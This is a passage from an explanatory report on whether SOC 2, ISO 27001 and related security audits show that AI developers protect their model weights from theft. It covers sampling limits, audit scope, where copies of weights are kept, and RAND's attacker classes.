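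The subject of an exception matters more for weight security than the number of exceptions. A late performance review for one manager is an exception under CC1 but has little bearing on theft. One engineer reading the weights without approval may be immaterial to the security of customers' data, and so to the auditor's opinion, yet be the most important fact in the report for a reader worried about theft.

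### Controls that belong to someone else

Most companies rent some of their infrastructure from suppliers, which auditors call *subservice organisations*. The company's managers choose how to treat each one. Under the *inclusive method*, the description and the examination cover the supplier's relevant controls. Under the *carve-out method*, the company states what it assumes the supplier does, and the auditor leaves out the supplier's controls.

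METR carved out Amazon Web Services, and QuesTek carved out both Amazon and Microsoft. Because Amazon runs the buildings, METR's carve-out removed CC6.4, the criterion on physical access, from Insight's examination. METR reviews Amazon's SOC 2 report once a year. This is sensible for a nonprofit with about 30 staff, which can hardly inspect Amazon's data centres, but it means METR's evidence on physical security is Amazon's report, which has its own exceptions and exclusions.

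A company can also assume that its customers will apply certain controls, which auditors call *complementary user entity controls*. Insight's opinion on QuesTek holds only if QuesTek's customers applied the controls expected of them, and Insight did not check whether they had. METR stated that it needed no such controls. These controls matter when a developer installs its model on a customer's own machines, because the opinion on the developer might then depend on safeguards that only the customer can carry out.

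Accountants also offer a broader examination, SOC for Cybersecurity, which normally covers a whole organisation. According to the comparison of SOC examinations, managers are responsible for every control in the security programme, including those that suppliers carry out, so they cannot exclude a supplier's controls from the examination. The company still sets its own security objectives.

### No named attacker

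A SOC 2 examination does not require anyone to name an attacker the system must stop. The company's commitments are usually about features such as encryption, and the criteria mention threats only in general terms. CC6.6 refers to "threats from sources outside its system boundaries", which covers both a teenager with a downloaded tool and a foreign intelligence service. CC7.2 groups malicious acts with natural disasters and errors. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the company could keep its commitments, and neither of Insight's opinions mentions possible attackers.

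The company may consider attackers in its risk assessment. Under CC3.2 it must identify and analyse its risks, and a point of focus suggests that it judge how likely each threat is and how much damage it would do. A careful developer could record that a state might try to steal its weights, then accept the risk, which the AICPA lists as one possible response along with avoiding, reducing and sharing it. The auditor could properly find that the company had assessed the risk, even though it had done nothing more to protect the weights.

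A developer could have the examination consider a particular kind of attacker. Commitments can come from public statements as well as contracts, so a developer might promise its customers that its weights would withstand an organised criminal group, and include the promise in its system description. The auditor would then have to judge whether the controls were suitable for keeping that promise. Companies can also add criteria from elsewhere. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Illustrative Type 2 SOC 2® Report* (2023), for example, adds the Alliance's own list of cloud controls. However, the AICPA expects criteria to allow "reasonably consistent measurements", which a prediction about criminals hardly does.

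### What a clean sample proves

The strongest part of a Type 2 report is the evidence that people followed the rules. How strong depends partly on how many cases the auditor examined, and a made-up example shows why. Suppose that a developer requires a second person to approve every access to its weights, and that staff open the weights 10,000 times a year. The auditor picks 25 of these accesses at random and finds a valid approval for each. (All the figures are illustrative. The Trust Services Criteria do not set a sample size, so the auditor decides.)

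If a share *p* of all accesses lacked approval, the chance that 25 random picks would all look fine is (1 − *p*)²⁵. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence, set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 11.3 per cent

So the auditor can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below 11.3 per cent, which means that up to about 1,130 of 10,000 accesses could have been made without approval. With a sample of 60, the limit falls to 4.9 per cent, or about 490 accesses, but a thief needs only one to steal the weights.

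These limits are worst cases, and the true rate may well be zero. The same formula gives the chance that a sample would be clean despite a real problem.

| Unapproved accesses among 10,000 | Chance that a sample of 25 shows none | Chance that a sample of 60 shows none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 94% |
| 100 | 78% | 55% |
| 500 | 28% | 5% |
| 1,130 | 5% | Under 0.1% |

An auditor is therefore likely to notice a rule that staff often ignore and unlikely to notice one they ignore a few times a year. For many business controls this is good enough. If 1 per cent of a company's invoices lack a signature, the loss is probably small and grows roughly in proportion to the failures. With weights, a thief who exploits a single failure can take everything the control was meant to protect. To be 95 per cent sure of catching one unapproved access among 10,000 accesses, the auditor would have to examine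 9,500.

A computer can check all 10,000 by comparing the log of every read of the weights with the log of approvals. Unlike a sample of approval requests, this comparison can also reveal people who bypassed the approval system. It still relies on a complete access log, which an attacker with enough control over the machines could alter.

Readers may not learn which method the auditor used. Insight promised to list the "nature, timing, and results" of its tests for QuesTek, a phrase that does not include sample size.

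### Testing an automated control once

Sampling matters less if software enforces the rule. For example, a storage system might block access to the weights until a second person approves the request. An auditor will often test such a control once, by watching an engineer try to open the weights without approval and checking that the system blocks the attempt. One test can be enough because software with the same settings treats every request of the same kind in the same way, while people forget, hurry and make exceptions. A single sound test can therefore support a stronger conclusion than a sample of 60 manual approvals with no errors.

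But the test shows only how the system behaved on one day with one configuration. To extend the result to a year, the auditor also needs evidence that nobody changed the settings, or that every change went through a reliable process. CC8 and CC5.2 cover this. One of CC5.2's points of focus is that managers understand how automated controls depend on more general controls over technology. METR describes a change process for its software in which someone other than the author must approve each change before the system deploys it and keeps a permanent record.

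The single test is also weak evidence if there are several ways to reach the weights. A developer may store copies for training, research and customer service, each with its own settings, so seeing one system refuse access is little evidence about the others. Emergency access needs a separate test, because many companies let a few administrators bypass approval when something breaks. To rely on one test for the whole year, an auditor would have to get the list of people who can bypass approval, find out who could add to it, and check every use of the bypass.

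## What does an ISO 27001 certificate test?

Before issuing an ISO 27001 certificate, the certifier checks that an organisation has identified the risks to its information, decided how to handle them, carried out those decisions and kept checking the results. This arrangement is called an *information security management system*. People inside or outside an organisation can use the standard to assess whether the organisation can meet its "own information security requirements" (ISO/IEC, 2022). An ISO 27001 auditor measures controls mainly against the organisation's own view of its risks, whereas a SOC 2 auditor measures them against the company's promises to its customers.

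### The duties in clauses 4 to 10

An organisation that claims to conform to ISO 27001 must meet every requirement in clauses 4 to 10, whatever its size or business.

Clause 4 requires the organisation to identify who has an interest in its security and what they require, and to set the boundaries of the management system. These parties could include members of the public whom a stolen AI model might harm, but the organisation decides which of their requirements the system will address. Under clause 5, top management must adopt a security policy, assign responsibilities and provide resources. Clause 6 covers planning, including risk assessment and treatment, and clause 7 covers staff competence, awareness and document control.

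Clause 8 requires the organisation to carry out its plans and to repeat the risk assessment at planned intervals and whenever significant changes occur. This is useful for weights because a developer that trains a much more dangerous model has arguably made a significant change and should reconsider who might want to steal it. Clause 9 requires the organisation to measure its performance, run internal audits and have top management review the results. Clause 10 requires it to correct failures, look for their causes and check whether the same failures exist elsewhere.

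These are management duties, and a developer could meet most of them without its auditor learning much about the machines that store its weights. The risk assessment links these duties to those machines.

### Who decides which risks are acceptable

The organisation first sets its risk criteria, including the level of risk it will accept. It then identifies risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its information, and gives each one an owner. For each risk, it estimates the consequences and the "realistic likelihood", uses these to work out a risk level, and compares that level with its criteria. ISO 27001 requires repeated assessments to produce consistent and comparable results. It does not prescribe a scale for rating risks or limit how much risk an organisation may accept.

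ISO/IEC (2024), which sets rules for bodies that certify against ISO 27001, associates information security risk with threats that exploit vulnerabilities "and thereby cause harm to an organization". If someone steals the weights of a dangerous model, much of the harm may fall on people outside the organisation. A developer can include that harm in its assessment, and a law or contract may give it a reason to. A developer that counted only its own losses would probably assess the risk as lower.

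The organisation next decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept each risk, the same options as under SOC 2. ISO/IEC call accepting a risk "retaining the risk by informed choice". The organisation then chooses controls to carry out these decisions and writes a treatment plan. Each risk's owner must approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains.

### The 93 reference controls

After choosing its controls, the organisation checks them against Annex A of the standard to make sure it has not overlooked any it needs. Annex A lists 93 controls in four themes.

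| Theme | Controls | Examples that bear on the theft of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational | 37 | Segregation of duties, threat intelligence, access rights, supplier security |
| People | 8 | Background checks before hiring and afterwards, confidentiality agreements, reporting of security events |
| Physical | 14 | Entry controls, continuous monitoring of premises, handling of storage media |
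| Technological | 34 | Restriction of privileged access, data leakage prevention, monitoring for anomalies, separation of networks |

Control 8.12, data leakage prevention, is the closest control to a limit on egress bandwidth. It requires measures on systems, networks and devices that "process, store or transmit sensitive information", which would include servers that hold weights. This is more specific than SOC 2's criterion on the movement of information, but Annex A does not specify the measures or how much data they should let through. Control 8.29 similarly requires security testing during development, but not a penetration test.

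An organisation can leave out an Annex A control if it can justify the omission. It can also design its own controls or take them from another source. *ISO/IEC 27001 Custom controls* (2025), a guide by the consultancy IsecT, concludes that the Annex A controls are "discretionary, not mandatory for certification". This follows from the wording of the standard, under which the organisation decides which controls are necessary and then checks them against Annex A.

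The organisation records these choices in a *Statement of Applicability*, which lists the necessary controls, the reasons for including them, whether each is in place, and the reasons for leaving out any Annex A control. The statement can therefore include controls that the organisation has chosen but not yet implemented. According to DEWR, Australia's employment department, the statement shows that the organisation has considered a comprehensive set of candidate controls.

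The security company Sophos has published its *Statement of Applicability*, which marks 92 of the 93 controls as applicable. Its reasons for including controls fall into four groups: legal requirements, contracts, business needs or best practice, and the results of the risk assessment. For the control on security policies, the reason given is "Business Requirements (Policy/Procedures)". Such a document shows which kinds of control a company uses, but little about how strong they are. If an AI developer published one, a "yes" beside control 8.12 would not show whether a thief would need half an hour or a month to copy the weights out.

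### Two developers, two decisions, one certificate

Suppose two developers, A and B, hold equally dangerous models. Each scores its risks by multiplying likelihood (1 to 5) by consequence (1 to 5). Both give the theft of their weights by a foreign intelligence service a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 5, for a score of 15.

Developer A accepts risks that score 10 or less, so it must treat this one. It caps the bandwidth out of the environment that holds the weights, requires a second person to approve access, and repeats background checks on staff with privileged accounts. It judges that these measures reduce the likelihood to 2, and the risk owner accepts the remaining score of 10.

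Developer B accepts risks that score up to 15. Its risk owner signs an acceptance of the espionage risk, noting that resisting a state would cost too much and slow down research, and B adds no protection against it.

Both developers have defined criteria, applied them consistently and obtained the risk owner's approval, so both could receive a certificate. Their Statements of Applicability could even look the same. Both could mark data leakage prevention as applicable and in place, although for A this is a bandwidth cap and for B it is software that scans outgoing e-mail for customer records.

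An auditor has some power to object to a client's risk assessment. According to PAB's *Assessment Checklist for ISO/IEC 27006:2020 + ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* (2021), which the Philippine accreditation body uses to examine certifiers, auditors must have the client demonstrate that its risk assessment is "relevant and adequate", and must establish that its procedures are sound. If B had rated the likelihood of espionage as 1 while its own security team was reporting attempts by state hackers, the auditor could reasonably find that B had not assessed a realistic likelihood. But B's assessment is as realistic as A's. They differ in how much risk they are willing to accept, which clauses 4 to 10 leave to the organisation.

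Someone who read the documents behind the certificates could tell the two developers apart. Under ISO 27001, a named person at B had to accept the risk of state theft, and B had to keep a record of its risk assessment and treatment. Anyone judging a claim that weights are protected would therefore learn more from the risk acceptance criteria and the treatment plan for theft than from the certificate.

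### Accreditation and the two-stage audit

Private certification bodies, not ISO, certify organisations, and national accreditation bodies check that these certifiers are competent and impartial. The United Kingdom's accreditation body is UKAS, whose *Transition to ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024* (2024) required all certifiers it accredits for ISO 27001 to meet the new edition of the rules for certifiers by 31 July 2025.

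PAB's checklist predates the 2024 edition, but it also restates the general rules for certifying management systems (ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015), which that edition still relies on. These rules limit conflicts of interest. For example, a certifier that has carried out a client's internal audits must wait two years before certifying that client's system.

The first certification audit has two stages. PAB's checklist requires the client to have completed at least one internal audit and one management review of the system by then.

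In stage 1, the auditors study the documents, including the risk assessment and the chosen controls, and decide whether the client is ready for stage 2. They report any areas of concern that could count as failures in that stage, and the client gets time to resolve them.

In stage 2, the auditors visit the client to judge whether its management system works in practice. They interview staff, read records and check that the controls are in place and meet the client's stated objectives. PAB says one aim of this stage is to confirm that the client "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". The certifiers' rules include guidance on reviewing Annex A controls, and the contents list of the final draft, ISO/IEC (2023), shows separate columns for system testing and visual inspection. Auditors can therefore look at live systems, but they check whether a control is present and working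 and do not try to get round it as a thief would.

A developer may not want auditors to see exactly how it protects its weights. Under PAB's checklist, the certifier asks in advance whether the client will withhold sensitive information. If the certifier cannot audit the system adequately without that information, the audit has to wait until the parties agree on access, but otherwise it can go ahead. PAB does not require a certificate to say what the client withheld, so a reader would not know whether the auditors had seen the controls on weights.

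When an organisation fails to meet a requirement, the auditors record a *nonconformity*, which they commonly grade as major or minor. A certifier can usually issue a certificate while minor nonconformities remain open, provided it accepts the client's plan to correct them. If the client has several sites and the auditors find a nonconformity at one, it must apply the corrective procedure at every site the certificate covers. For example, an unusual exception to the rule on weight access at one site should prompt a search for similar exceptions at the others.

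### Three years between full audits

The certification cycle lasts three years. The certifier carries out surveillance audits in the first and second years, the first within 12 months of the certification decision, and a recertification audit in the third year, before the certificate expires. The client must also tell the certifier without delay about major changes to the management system or the scope of its operations.

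This schedule suits an organisation that changes slowly. During a three-year certificate, a frontier developer may train several generations of models, move weights to new data centres and double its staff. The certifier learns of these changes at the next surveillance audit, unless the developer reports them earlier. A Type 2 SOC 2 report does not cover the months after its period either, but its dates show this limit. An ISO 27001 certificate has an expiry date up to three years ahead, so readers can easily mistake it for continuing assurance.

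### How many days the auditors spend

The length of an audit depends mostly on headcount. The certifier counts everyone who works under the organisation's control, wherever they are. The audit firm usd's *New Requirements of ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024* notes that the 2024 rules include freelancers and others who are not members of the organisation.

European Accreditation's *Question 48.5*, an answer on audit time from the association of European accreditation bodies, gives 10 audit days for 50 people and 13 days for 150. Tripling the headcount thus added three days, or 30 per cent. These two figures allow a rough estimate for a developer with 3,000 people, which is 20 times 150:

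- if every further tripling adds three days, the audit takes 13 + 3 × (ln 20 / ln 3) ≈ 21 days;
- if every further tripling adds 30 per cent, it takes 13 × 1.3^(ln 20 / ln 3) ≈ 27 days.

The certifier would take the actual number from the full table in the rules and adjust it for factors such as complexity and outsourcing. European Accreditation's *Question 36.8 Audit time for ISO/IEC 27006* (2018) confirmed that certifiers should treat the table in the earlier edition as a continuum, so an audit does not suddenly lengthen when a company hires one more person.

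The certifier can also reduce the headcount when many people do identical work. Under European Accreditation's *Question 48.6 Audit time determination to ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024*, 49 technicians with the same tasks can count as seven, the square root of 49. If 900 of the developer's 3,000 people did the same customer support job, they could count as 30. The effective headcount would fall to 2,130, but the estimated audit time would fall by only one or two days.

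An audit of 24 days, the middle of the range, comes to 192 hours at eight hours a day. If auditors spent all of it on the 93 controls, they would have about two hours for each and no time for clauses 4 to 10 or the report. This somewhat understates the effort, because the client helps the auditors and the certifier may add technical experts whose hours do not count. An attack by RAND's OC3 class, with ten experienced professionals working for three months, would take about 600 person-days, or 25 times as long as the audit. The attackers could spend all of that time on the weights, whereas the auditors have to cover everything from cabling to employment contracts.

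### ISO 42001 and CSA STAR Level 2

Anthropic lists two further credentials beside SOC 2 and ISO 27001. One is ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing the development and use of AI. It requires a management system much like the one in ISO 27001, but covering matters such as who is responsible for an AI system and what data went into it. The organisation must also assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society. A careful developer could include in that assessment what a thief might do with a stolen model, which its ISO 27001 risk assessment may leave out. However, ISO 42001 has no requirement aimed specifically at preventing the theft of weights. Certification could give a developer more reason to protect its weights, but it adds little evidence that the protection works.

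The two standards share a common structure, which ISO/IEC adopted partly so that organisations could run a single management system for several standards. Certifiers may also combine the audits. A developer's two certificates may therefore rest partly on the same evidence, such as internal audits and management reviews.

CSA STAR Level 2 is a credential for cloud services from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Level 1 is a self-assessment. Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA STAR Level 2* explains that Level 2 requires an audit by a third party and builds on a credential that the company already holds or is working towards. It comes in two forms:

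- *STAR Attestation* adds the Alliance's list of cloud controls, the Cloud Controls Matrix, to a SOC 2 examination. Cloud Security Alliance removes a listing after one year unless the company updates it.
- *STAR Certification* adds the same list to an ISO 27001 audit and follows the ISO 27001 cycle. According to Microsoft's *Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) STAR Certification*, the auditor also scores the maturity of the company's management in each area of the matrix. The scores go into an internal report.

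STAR adds stronger evidence of protection against theft than ISO 42001 does, because the auditor works from a list of safeguards that the company did not write. This makes it harder for a company to omit a common cloud safeguard unnoticed. But the list covers cloud services, so the audit could exclude a research cluster that no customer uses. Each form of STAR also extends an existing audit, so a developer that cites SOC 2, ISO 27001 and STAR Level 2 has had fewer than three independent examinations.

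### What outsiders can find out

Under PAB's checklist, the certifier must confirm on request whether an ISO 27001 certificate is valid, who holds it, and which standard, scope and location it covers. The certificate also identifies the version of the Statement of Applicability, so a customer can ask for that version. Nearly everything else the certifier learns is confidential, including the findings and any nonconformities.

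SOC 2 reports, by contrast, are rarely public, but a customer who obtains one can read the findings. For example, Microsoft's *Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) STAR Attestation* explains that anyone can download the STAR attestation for Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, from the Alliance's registry, while the SOC 2 Type 2 report requires an Azure account.

The certifiers' rules also prohibit certified companies from making misleading statements about their certificates, implying that a certificate covers activities outside its scope, or suggesting that the certifier has approved a product. A developer that presented its ISO 27001 certificate as approval of a model's security would probably break these rules, and the certifier could demand a correction or withdraw the certificate.

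| | SOC 2 | ISO 27001 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the controls | The company, to meet the AICPA's criteria and its own commitments to customers | The organisation, from its own risk assessment, with reasons for leaving out any of the 93 reference controls |
| Who examines them | An independent accounting firm | An accredited certification body |
| What the examiner tests | Type 1: the design of controls. Type 2: their design and operation | Whether the management system meets clauses 4 to 10, and whether the chosen controls are in place and meet the organisation's objectives |
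| For how long | Type 1: one date. Type 2: a stated past period | A three-year certificate, with a surveillance audit in each of the first two years |
| What the public may see | Usually only that a report exists; customers and partners may obtain the report, which in Type 2 includes tests and exceptions | The holder, scope, location and status of the certificate; the Statement of Applicability only if the organisation shares it, and normally not the audit findings |
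| Which attackers it considers | None by name, unless the company's commitments specify them | Those in the organisation's risk assessment, which it may decide to accept |

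## Does the audited scope include the systems that hold the weights?

An audit gives direct evidence about how well weights are protected from theft only if its scope includes machines that hold them. The company chooses that scope under both SOC 2 and ISO 27001. Copies of the weights usually exist in many places, and AI developers mostly describe their audits' scope by naming the products they sell.

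### Where the copies are

Training creates the first copies. A cluster of thousands of specialised chips holds the current weights in memory and keeps adjusting them. Chips and network links often fail at that scale, so the software regularly saves a *checkpoint*, a stored copy from which training can restart. A hypothetical 90-day run that saves a checkpoint every four hours would produce 540. Engineers delete most of them, but a checkpoint from the last week would be worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model.

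Researchers copy the weights to other machines to test the model for dangerous abilities, adapt it to new tasks or study how it works. Some of this work produces smaller versions. If a model fills two terabytes with 16 bits for each number, a version with 4 bits for each fills half a terabyte. At one megabyte per second, a thief would need about six days to copy out the smaller version, instead of 23 for the original.

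Customers' requests go to *inference servers*, the machines that run a finished model. A large model needs several chips to run, and each group of chips needs a full copy of the weights, so thousands of copies of a popular model may be in memory at once. Employees may use a model on separate servers months before its release. Partners hold copies too. Anthropic, for example, offers its Claude models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Backups of any of these systems may also contain the weights.

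A developer may not have a complete list of the systems that hold its weights. In its ASL-3 report, Anthropic mentioned code repositories that contain model weights, and listed employees' devices, hosting servers and outside services among the routes an attacker might use. It also wrote that introducing egress limits had forced it to understand how data left its internal systems. That is a reason to ask any developer how it knows where its weights are.

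### What developers say their audits cover

OpenAI gives the most detail. Its web page *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, shows which of eight business products are in scope for SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 27701, a related privacy standard. Six of them, including ChatGPT Enterprise, the API Platform and the coding assistant Codex, are in scope for all three. ChatGPT Business and OpenAI Presence, a platform for voice and chat agents, are in scope for two. The page has no row for training clusters, research machines or internal tools. The auditors may still have covered them, because a list of products would not include them in any case.

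OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, where the company shares its security documents, describes the ISO 27001 certificate as covering a management system "for OpenAI's API, ChatGPT Enterprise, and ChatGPT Edu services". This most naturally means that the certificate covers what OpenAI needs to run those services, but not a cluster used only to train future models. The wording could also include training clusters, since they produce the models that the services run.

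The portal also shows that OpenAI's SOC 2 reports cover security, availability, confidentiality and privacy. The confidentiality category would matter for weights if OpenAI had designated them as confidential information for the audit. OpenAI presents the portal's documents as evidence that it can protect customers' data and does not mention weights in this connection.

Anthropic's public statements suggest a similar scope. The Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026), which certifies Claude for use by Texas government bodies, places Claude for Enterprise and the Claude API in Anthropic's "SOC 2 Type II–assessed production environment". This phrase describes infrastructure as well as products, so it is better evidence that the audit covered the inference servers. Engineers normally use "production" for the systems that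 serve customers, as opposed to those for development and testing, so the term would usually exclude a training cluster. But companies use the word differently, and the Texas document does not say whether the environment includes training or research systems.

Anthropic lists its credentials on a support page about "commercial products such as Claude for Work and the Anthropic API" and refers users of its consumer plans to another page. This distinction doesn't matter to a thief, because a stolen model is equally useful whether it served consumers or businesses.

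None of these statements quotes the scope of Anthropic's ISO 27001 certificate, and public registries do not supply it. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) shows an entry for ISO 42001 without any scope wording. It has no entry for the STAR Level 2 assessment that Anthropic cited in May 2025, so it doesn't show what that assessment covered. The Alliance's entry for OpenAI, *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu* (2024), lists products in its title but records only a Level 1 self-assessment. Mistral, a French developer, states that it "complies with" SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 and offers its reports on request, but it doesn't name any product or system.

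A certificate can be much more specific. *Certificate of Registration* (2024), the ISO 27001 certificate that the audit firm Schellman issued to Microsoft, is 21 pages long, and its scope includes the development, operations and infrastructure of Azure services. An AI developer could ask its certifier for similar wording that names model development. The Microsoft certificate expired in June 2026, but readers can check for a newer one in Schellman's public directory of clients and valid certificate numbers.

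A company can give a SOC 3 report to anyone, and the report normally includes a short description of the system's boundaries, which makes it the best public document for checking scope. According to the *OpenAI* page on StackPosture, a website that tracks suppliers' credentials, OpenAI offered a SOC 3 report for public download as of June 2026. StackPosture's summary of the underlying SOC 2 scope names only the API Platform and three ChatGPT products.

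### What a list of products implies

Product names still allow some inferences. The table shows whether a scope limited to an API and business products probably covers each place that holds weights.

| Place | Inside the audited scope? |
|---|---|
| Inference servers for business customers | Probably, because the products cannot work without them |
| Inference servers for consumers | Unclear; yes if they share machines with the business products |
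| Servers that staff use to run unreleased models | Unclear; probably not if they are separate |
| Training clusters | Probably not |
| Checkpoint storage and backups | Unclear; more likely if the product's servers load weights from the same storage |
| Research and evaluation machines | Probably not |
| Partner clouds | Probably not; the partner's own audits may cover them |

Developers keep their newest models on the systems most likely to be outside the audited scope. Before release, a model exists only on training, research and internal machines. California's SB 53 requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, and a credential that covers only released products does little to support that description.

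An audit that covers only the API can still provide some evidence about the training cluster if the two share company-wide controls. For example, researchers and product engineers may log in through the same service, use the same managed laptops and go through the same background checks. The audit provides much weaker evidence about the controls closest to the weights, such as storage permissions, egress limits and access approvals, because engineers set these separately for each environment. The auditor also has no reason to sample from the research environment if the audit boundary excludes it.

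### When the cloud has its own report

If a developer has carved its cloud supplier out of its SOC 2 examination, a reader relying on both companies' reports has to check that the supplier's report covers the service and region that hold the weights, and that its period overlaps with the developer's.

A cloud provider and an AI developer can both have clean audit reports while the developer's weights are exposed. Suppose the developer keeps checkpoints in rented storage and an engineer accidentally gives every employee permission to read them. The provider's auditors would find nothing wrong, because the storage enforced the permissions as the developer set them. The developer's auditors could find the mistake, but only if their scope included the research account that holds the checkpoints.

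A supplier's credential does not pass to its customers. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, holds an ISO 42001 certificate but tells customers that their organisation is "not automatically certified by association", and refers them to the certificate for the list of covered services. Similarly, when a cloud company sells Claude, Anthropic's credentials would not show how well that company protects the copy on its own servers. A reader would need the cloud company's own report, with the service that runs Claude in its scope.

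### After the audit period ends

OpenAI says its latest SOC 2 report covers 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026. The previous one covers the first half of 2025. The two periods have no gap between them, which is good practice. But an auditor can finish a report only after its period ends, so a customer who asked for the latest report in May 2026 would probably have received one whose period had ended almost 11 months earlier.

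A frontier developer may well keep the same login rules for 11 months, but the places that hold its weights will almost certainly change, and those places determine whether the old audit boundary is still right.

Companies often cover the time since the audit period ended with a *bridge letter*, in which managers state that, as far as they know, the controls have not changed materially. The auditor does not test or sign this statement.

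A bridge letter can also be honest and still omit a change that affects the security of the weights. If the audited system is an API, managers may reasonably decide that a new training cluster is not a material change to it. The letter would then report no material changes, even if the developer had copied its most valuable weights to a new site that month.

### Who may read the full report

The system description in the full SOC 2 report would settle most of these questions, but developers share the report only under conditions. Salesforce gives its customers OpenAI's report only after they accept a legally binding agreement, under which the report is OpenAI's confidential information. Readers must have the authority to accept the terms on their employer's behalf. Anthropic and Mistral provide their documents on request.

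Some secrecy is reasonable, but the people who can see the audit boundary are mostly customers checking that their own data is safe, and they have little reason to ask about training clusters. If a customer noticed that the report excluded every research system, the confidentiality terms would probably prevent them from publishing that. Researchers, journalists and the public can't check the boundary at all.

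A developer can disclose the scope of its audit without disclosing its controls. METR published its whole report, and the title of METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) names the single platform that the auditor examined. A developer that wants to keep the rest private could still publish one sentence stating whether its SOC 2 boundary includes the clusters that train its models, and an attacker would learn very little from it.

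### What auditors of model developers are told to check

Guidance for auditors has begun to deal with this problem. The Cloud Security Alliance publishes an AI Controls Matrix, a list of controls for AI systems in 18 subject areas, with separate instructions for companies that develop and train models. One control, A&A-02, calls for an independent assessment at least once a year. Under this control, Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tells auditors to take four steps:

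1. obtain the developer's existing reports, such as SOC 2 Type II, ISO 27001 or ISO 42001;
2. confirm that training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure are within their scope;
3. check that the audits take place every year and include material changes, such as new model architectures;
4. find out whether the developer fixed earlier findings and whether independent auditors verified the fixes.

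An auditor who follows these steps cannot accept a SOC 2 report for a chat product as evidence about the training cluster, presumably because such reports do not always cover training.

The guidelines also give auditors a way to find models that a developer has overlooked. Under AIS-04, a control on secure development, auditors should obtain a complete inventory of the models the developer built or modified during the audit period and compare it with training job logs, model design repositories and deployment pipelines. A training job with no matching entry means that a model, and at least one copy of its weights, is missing from the developer's records. The Alliance intends the inventory for sampling models to test, but the comparison would also help locate weights.

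The Alliance's guidelines provide limited evidence about theft. The same control calls for auditors to verify that the developer signs its weights and checkpoints and validates them before use. Signing shows whether someone has altered a file, but it doesn't stop a thief from copying it. Neither SOC 2 nor ISO 27001 requires auditors to follow the guidelines.

The advice to developers is also looser than the advice to auditors. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) recommends that assessments focus on the components, processes and data the developer is responsible for, as set out in the scope of its services and products. A developer could follow this and still define its services as an API, but an auditor following the advice to auditors would then have to object.

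### Questions for a reviewer with the full report

A reviewer who obtains the full SOC 2 report, perhaps as a customer or an adviser to a regulator, can work through the following questions in order. Most of them also apply to an ISO 27001 certificate if the reviewer can see the supporting documents.

1. **Which system did the auditor examine?** The title and the system description should name it. Look for a list of exclusions, since companies often leave out development and research accounts.
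2. **Where are the weights?** The report is unlikely to answer this, so ask the developer for a list that includes checkpoints, compressed versions, backups and partners' copies. Ask how it compiled the list and whether it compared the list with its training logs.
3. **Which of those places are inside the boundary?** Mark each one as inside, outside or unclear, and ask the developer to settle the unclear ones in writing. If every place is outside, the report is evidence only about company-wide habits, and the remaining questions matter much less.
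4. **Who runs each place?** Wherever the report carves out a supplier, get the supplier's own report and check that it covers the same service, region and period.
5. **Do the company's commitments cover the weights?** If they concern only customers' data, the auditor may have judged the controls on the right machines against the wrong goal.
6. **Did the auditor test controls in the places that hold weights?** A sample of 25 access requests from the whole company may include none for the training cluster. Read the exceptions with the same question in mind.
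7. **What has changed since the period ended?** Ask for the date of every new cluster, supplier and model since then. If the developer offers a bridge letter, ask whether "no material changes" refers to the weights or only to the product.

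## How far do the audited controls reach on the security-level scale?

Even if a developer's audits cover every system that holds its weights, a reader still needs to know how capable a thief, if any, the audited controls would stop. The reader can compare those controls with the benchmarks that RAND attached to its five security levels.

### Which attacks each class can carry out

RAND built its lists of security measures from the attacks those measures have to stop. For each of 38 attack techniques, experts scored every attacker class's chance of success from 1 (up to 20 per cent) to 5 (more than 80 per cent), in steps of 20 percentage points. In general, RAND put the defence against a technique into the list for the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1.

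The table shows the highest score RAND gave each class in each of its nine categories, with one technique as an example.

| Category | Techniques | Example | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Attacking software that nobody has updated | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a login | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
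| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Exploiting a bug in the login system | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the weights | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Tampering with machine-learning software the developer uses | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Tapping a cable | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical access | 7 | Leaving an infected USB stick in the car park | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
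| Supply chain | 3 | Attacking through a supplier's equipment | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

These scores do not give the odds that an attack on a certified developer would succeed. RAND told its experts to assume that the victim was an average technology company with security at about SL1. It also counted an attack as a success if it brought the thief directly closer to the weights, even if further steps remained.

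OC2 attackers score above 1 on 15 of the 38 techniques, OC3 attackers on 29, OC4 on 37 and OC5 on all 38. The largest increase is from OC2, the opportunists, to OC3, which includes crime syndicates and insiders. Bribery and extortion account for part of it, since both go from a score of 1 to 4. RAND writes that eight techniques are likely to be out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but within reach of OC4 or OC5, though by its own scores there are nine, including planting an agent among job applicants and picking up secrets from a device's electrical emissions.

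### Audited controls beside RAND's measures

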